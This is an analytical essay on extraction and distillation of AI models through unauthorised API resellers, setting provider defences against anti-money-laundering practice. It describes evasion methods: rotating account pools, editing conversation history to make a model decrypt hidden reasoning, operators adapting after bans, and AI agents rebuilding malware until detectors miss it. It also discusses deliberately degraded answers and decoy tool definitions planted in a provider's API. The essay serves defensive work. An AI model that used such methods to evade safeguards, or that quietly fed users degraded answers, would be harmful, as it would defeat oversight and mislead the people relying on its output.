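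Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are a poor measure of success. The rules also help police find suspects, and they may deter crimes or make them less profitable, effects that a count of frozen accounts would miss. The total amount of criminal money is a rough guess, so any estimate of the percentage seized is too. These replies are fair, but they do not show that the benefits are large. Deterrence is hard to measure, but banks and governments have had decades to produce better evidence of it.

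Seizure is an even worse measure for an AI provider, because the provider cannot take back answers its model has already given. The provider needs to know how much material an extractor collects before being stopped, and whether the extractor can easily start again. A system that identified every campaign only after it ended would do well if judged by its investigations, but it would prevent very little extraction.

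The harm to lawful customers is easier to see. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Many banks had decided that serving respondent banks in poor or risky countries was not worth the expense and the danger of a fine. Compliance was only one cause of this retreat, which left some small countries with few links to the dollar system.

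Providers could produce the same result by making resellers pay for every customer's misconduct. A reseller in Nairobi with 300 students as customers earns little from each, so it would probably drop any student whose usage looked unusual. Large companies could afford the checks and would gain the students who could pay. The tiers described above reduce this danger if small customers can use capable models at modest volume while staying anonymous to the provider. Extraction takes many requests, so expensive checks on people who send 20 a day would add little protection.

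American regulators have reached a similar conclusion about banks. Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, banks would direct more attention to high-risk customers and face major penalties only for "significant or systemic" failures to run a properly designed programme. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that regulators would stop pursuing defects that are "isolated, technical, or immaterial".

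A provider should not punish an aggregator for one missing form. But even an isolated failure to catch one customer can let that customer collect ten million exchanges, so the provider should judge a failure by the volume and the model involved. It could also test a reseller's checks directly, for example by having its own staff open accounts under false names and seeing whether the reseller notices.

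The American system also has gaps as a model. Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that FATF and two other international bodies concluded in December 2026 that the United States was falling short against money laundering and terrorist financing. Regulators may be right that banks produce too much paperwork, but the country has also given up its register of company owners and its plan to attach more details to cross-border payments. AI providers would most like to have those two measures for resellers.

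### What an unlicensed reseller has to lose

A bank obeys these rules partly because a regulator can take away its licence, capital and access to dollars. An authorised cloud platform or a large aggregator similarly has contracts and a reputation to lose. It may also have its own reasons to cooperate, since vetting customers helps protect it from fraud. Lenhard first encountered token fraud as an engineer at an AI gateway, where people opened accounts in bulk to collect free credits.

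A transfer station has no contract to lose. Its main assets are its accounts, unused credit and customer list, and a ban affects only the accounts and the credit.

Suppose an account costs an operator $5, including the phone number and the card, and earns $1 a day. If the provider takes 30 days to ban it, the operator makes a $25 profit and buys another. With a ban after three days, the operator loses $2 on each account and has to raise prices or stop. The price of resold access is therefore a guide to how much pressure operators are under, and discounts above 90% suggest that pressure is low. It is only a rough guide, because some operators also earn money from stolen credit, substituted models or the sale of logs.

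Pressure on suppliers may work better than pressure on operators. Tremblay makes this argument about Chinese state hacking in *Digital Deterrence Through Financial Controls*. Criminal charges seldom reach people in China, sanctions lists fall behind, and victims who want to sue often cannot identify the attacker. Tremblay proposes using money laundering law against the networks that pay for and support the attacks, because those networks depend on the global financial system. Transfer stations also rely on outside firms for cards, phone numbers and network connections. A company that issues thousands of virtual cards to account merchants may well have a licence that it could lose.

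Their income is harder to reach because most customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, which are Chinese services outside American control. Some of it could be reached through cryptocurrency, which Chainalysis reports helps this market operate. FinCEN has used Section 311 against Huione Group, a Cambodian business that handled cryptocurrency for criminals. But using Section 311 against resellers of chatbot access would be drastic, and they could stop accepting cryptocurrency.

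Sanctions on the relay software itself would probably fail. According to Chambers' *Section 311 Action Against Huione Group*, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that runs as software. A court challenge overturned the sanctions, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025. Programs such as sub2api are free to download and have lawful uses, so a government would have to pursue the people who run them.

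The large companies that buy from transfer stations look like better targets, because they have brands, foreign customers and suppliers. Hansen wants the Commerce Department to put Chinese laboratories involved in distillation on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. But the department had already listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and both appear in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A listing may even make a laboratory more dependent on covert access, because the laboratory has already lost the lawful business that a further penalty could threaten.

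## Responding, and checking that the response works

Sanctions and lawsuits take months or years and seldom reach a transfer station, so a provider usually has to stop a campaign itself. Its options range from quietly watching the accounts to sending them deliberately degraded answers. A stronger response is not always better, because honest customers may share the accounts and some responses show the operator how it was detected.

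| Response | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the accounts | None | Some loss of privacy | Nothing |
| Ask for identity | Removes accounts whose holders can't answer | Delay, and exclusion of people without suitable documents | That the account looks suspicious |
| Limit rates | Slows heavily used accounts | Interrupts large legitimate jobs | Roughly where the limit is |
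| Withhold or summarise reasoning | Makes each exchange less useful for training | Customers can't check how the model reached its answer | Nothing about detection, because the rule applies to everyone |
| Block requests | Stops the requests that a classifier recognises | Some harmless requests fail | Which requests the classifier recognises |
| Ban a whole pool | Ends collection until the operator has new accounts | The relay's other customers lose access | That the provider has linked the accounts |
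| Alter answers | Lowers the value of the data collected | Worse answers, without warning | Nothing, unless someone checks the answers |

The longer a provider watches suspicious accounts before acting, the more answers the extractor collects. At Alibaba's peak rate, a week spent gathering more evidence would have let it collect about 20 million more answers from Anthropic's models. Watching makes most sense for a day or two, when a few known accounts could lead to the rest of a pool of accounts.

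Identity checks burden some customers more than others. In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes people exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts.

Rate limits on individual accounts do little to restrict a large pool of accounts. If 5,000 accounts can each send 100 requests a day, the pool can send 500,000 a day. Moonshot's lightly used relay accounts would have stayed below any sensible limit.

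Bans work much better when they come quickly. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, which averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day each. If Anthropic had closed every account within two hours, each would have collected about 70 exchanges, and Alibaba would have needed about 42,000 new accounts a day to sustain that volume. But banning a relay's whole pool of accounts also cuts off its honest customers, much as lawful customers lost service when banks withdrew from risky countries.

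### Protecting the reasoning

The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. Anthropic explains that extractors could change the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print a block.

Anthropic's countermeasure, called preserved thinking, makes reasoning usable only in its original context. The API checks that the messages, instructions and tools before a block of reasoning are the same as when the block was generated. If they have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the block and let Claude answer without it. On several models, this check adds to the rule, described earlier, that ties a block to one account and any linked accounts. Anthropic also restricts the transfer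 of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

Legitimate software also edits conversations. A coding agent may shorten a long session, insert a reminder or change its tools partway through. Its developers may now have to rewrite those features. They could remove the reasoning instead, but that can significantly increase the number of output tokens. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything, so the burden falls partly on companies that compete with those products. The account restriction does benefit honest customers, because a leaked transcript is less likely to expose private information in the reasoning.

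Anthropic introduced the context check in stages. It applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts.

Customers can still read a summary of the reasoning, and the evidence is mixed on how much protection summarising gives. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic found a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so the 8.6-point difference could be most of the gain from training or a small part of it.

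The difference may also shrink with further training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests of such defences stop when distillation ends, whereas a capable laboratory would probably continue with reinforcement learning. They trained one small student on a teacher's full reasoning and another on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second student did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two scored about the same on the harder maths tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The students had at most three billion parameters and learned only maths, so the result may not hold for a frontier laboratory's models. Still, it suggests that showing summaries instead of full reasoning mainly makes copying more expensive.

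### What the October 2026 results measure

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Besides preserved thinking, these methods include a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to recover hidden reasoning. 许 reports that accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

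Anthropic measured the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is narrower than "data harvested". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Extractors can still collect Claude's answers, and Wang's student model learned well from answers combined with another model's reasoning. Extractors have therefore probably lost less than the fall in reasoning tokens suggests.

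The range is also wide. If distillers had been extracting 100 million reasoning tokens a day, a 90% fall would leave 10 million and a 99% fall would leave one million.

Radar Digital notes that the figures are Anthropic's own estimates for its platform. These estimates depend on how much extraction the company can recognise. Suppose distillers extract 100 million tokens a day and a provider recognises 90 million of them. After it introduces new defences, it recognises only 4.5 million a day, an apparent fall of 95%. If it still recognises 90% of extraction, the true total is 5 million and extraction has fallen by 95%. But if the surviving campaigns are the best disguised and it now recognises only 15% of extraction, the true total is 30 million, a fall of 70%.

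Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. We would expect a large fall in the first weeks if the defences had defeated existing methods, whether or not extractors can find new ones.

The classifier's stated false positive rate is below 0.1%, but wrongful blocks can still affect many customers. If the rate applies to single requests and the errors are independent, a coding session of 200 requests has up to an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The customer may also have to pay for the blocked request. An automatic refund when a reviewer overturns a block would remove that cost without making extraction cheaper.

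### Should a provider spoil its answers?

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering the answers sent to suspected extractors. The best-studied method, antidistillation sampling, raises the probability of tokens that would make a student model worse. It uses a stand-in student to estimate the damage. In outline, the new probability of token $t$ is

$$P'(t) \propto P(t)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the ordinary probability, $\Delta(t)$ is the estimated damage to the student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the model would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.66, which gives it a 52% chance. The model now writes its second choice slightly more often than its first.

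The case for altering answers is that the other responses come too late for data an extractor already has. A ban leaves a laboratory with the millions of answers it has already collected, but if some of those answers were altered, the laboratory has to check them all or risk damaging its model. Operators also notice a ban at once but may not notice altered answers for weeks. Altered answers even reach laboratories that never contact the provider, such as those that buy transcripts from a reseller.

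These advantages depend on the method damaging students in practice. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined antidistillation sampling on school maths problems. In the original evaluation, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the teacher's by 20%. But that evaluation assumed an extractor who asked each question once and trained on the unedited answers. When Libon and colleagues tidied the answers before training and allowed twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the three mildest settings. A provider can't easily forbid repeated questions, because honest customers who receive worse answers will also ask again.

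Further training also undoes much of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues tested the same method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, and no provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

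Both studies used small models and maths problems, so other methods might do better. But *DistillGuard* (2026), which tested several defences, also concludes that current ones fail. It used a very simple simulated extractor and describes its results as an upper bound on the protection these defences provide. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that researchers should test defences against extractors who filter the data or give more weight to its most useful parts.

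The harm to other people is much easier to predict. If extraction makes up 5% of a relay's traffic and the provider alters every answer, 95% of the altered answers go to users who are not extracting anything. If the provider had altered Claude's answers when Moonshot was passing them off as Kimi's, the altered answers would have reached Kimi's customers, who did not know they were using Claude and might have been asking about a drug dose or the security of a payment system.

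Even if people who use an unauthorised relay have no right to good answers, as supporters could argue, the provider can openly refuse to serve them, and then they know to look elsewhere. Someone who receives a subtly wrong answer gets no such warning and may pass the mistake on to others.

A less harmful variant adds decoys without changing the answers. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added fabricated tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

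On this evidence, a provider should not alter every answer it sends through a relay. It could justify altering the answers in a stream that it has confirmed as extraction and that no person appears to be reading, such as bulk answers to generated maths problems. Before doing so, it should check that the method still harms a student model after reinforcement learning, because otherwise it would risk its customers' trust for very little protection.

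### How operators adapt, and where they go

Operators often recover quickly from a ban, as Alibaba did with its second pool and the biology platform did within days. They also respond to opportunities. MiniMax, for example, switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. A provider should therefore expect a campaign to look different after every ban or model launch, and check whether its detectors still detect it.

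Automation could make this adaptation faster. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. That was hacking rather than extraction, but a relay operator could use immediate, specific error messages to adapt in much the same way. A provider can give operators less to learn from by closing all of a pool's accounts at once and by giving the same general explanation for different kinds of block. Vague explanations also make it harder for an honest developer to fix the problem or appeal, so a human reviewer should be able to give verified customers more detail.

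Blocking can also move extraction elsewhere. After Zhipu failed to get past Fable's safeguards, it continued with less protected models. Javaheri and colleagues cite this case as a sensible use of blocking in one dangerous field. The blocking protected Fable but didn't end the campaign, even at Anthropic.

Extraction can therefore fall much more at one provider than it does overall. Suppose an extractor collects 10 million exchanges a month from provider A and 2 million from provider B. New defences reduce its collection at A by 95%, to 500,000, and the extractor responds by quadrupling its collection at B to 8 million. Provider A could truthfully report a 95% reduction, but the total would have fallen by only 29%, from 12 million to 8.5 million.

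The remaining exchanges may be less valuable if B's model is weaker. A better measure would weight each exchange by how much it improves a student model, which providers could estimate with their own distillation experiments.

According to 许, Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to less protected models. It also said it had given up meaningful revenue, involving trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. A competitor that accepts this traffic gains a paying customer, so it has a financial reason not to investigate it closely.

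Providers could detect such moves by comparing monthly totals and the dates of new defences. If related traffic at B rises within days of a change at A, and B has launched no new model, some of the campaign has probably moved there. Anthropic could make a similar comparison on its own platform, because it introduced preserved thinking for new accounts first. If extraction fell among new accounts but rose among older, exempt ones, the operators had only switched to older accounts. Neither comparison would reveal a laboratory that gave up on accounts and began buying transcripts.

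### Estimating what the detectors miss

A provider can measure its detection rate by running test campaigns against itself. Staff who don't work on the detectors open accounts by several routes and collect answers on harmless subjects, without telling the reviewers. Suppose the detectors find 40 of 50 planted campaigns. That suggests a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If the same detectors have found 120 real campaigns, the true number is probably about 150, with a range of about 130 to 180.

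This calculation assumes that real campaigns are as easy to find as the planted ones. Staff tend to imitate campaigns they have already seen, while those that escape detection may look quite different. The provider should therefore include test campaigns that make up only a small share of a pool's traffic and some that replay real conversations, and measure the detection rate for each kind separately. It also has to keep the planted requests out of its reference traffic.

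The overlap between two detectors gives another estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one detector uses account timing and flags 200 pools, while another uses the content of requests and flags 150. Reviewers confirm them all, and 100 pools appear on both lists. The content detector has thus found 100 of the timing detector's 200 pools, or half. If the two are independent, it should also have found about half of all pools, so its 150 imply a total of 300:

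$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{100} = 300$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pools each detector found, and $m$ is the number of pools both found. Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different pools, which leaves about 50 undetected.

The estimate is too low if both detectors miss the same kinds of pool. Suppose neither can detect another 200 pools, because each account in them has its own steady client and carries real users' requests. These pools appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 300, but the true total is 500, of which 250 are unseen.

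This can happen even if the detectors find some of the pools that are hard to detect. Suppose there are 160 easy pools and 540 hard ones. The timing detector finds 128 of the easy pools and 72 of the hard ones, while the content detector finds 120 and 30. If the detectors are independent within each group, they share 96 easy pools and 4 hard ones. The lists again contain 200 and 150 pools with 100 in common, but 450 of the 700 pools are unseen, nine times as many as the formula suggests.

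Errors in the lists can instead make the estimate too high. If reviewers miss that 20 pools appear on both lists, the apparent overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 375. Innocent pools also inflate the estimate because they usually appear on only one list, so the provider should count only confirmed pools.

Planted campaigns can show whether two detectors are independent. If the content detector finds 60% of all planted campaigns but 85% of those that the timing detector finds, the same campaigns tend to be easy for both to find, and the overlap formula will underestimate how many campaigns both miss.

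Records from outside the provider are a better way to check for a blind spot that the test team shares with the detectors. Suppose a cooperating reseller's records and another provider's investigation identify 20 pools that extracted from Claude, and Anthropic's detectors had flagged only eight of them. That is a detection rate of 40%, whereas the overlap formula implied 83% (250 pools found out of an estimated 300). The sample is small, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 64%, so Anthropic should conclude that its detectors share a blind spot.
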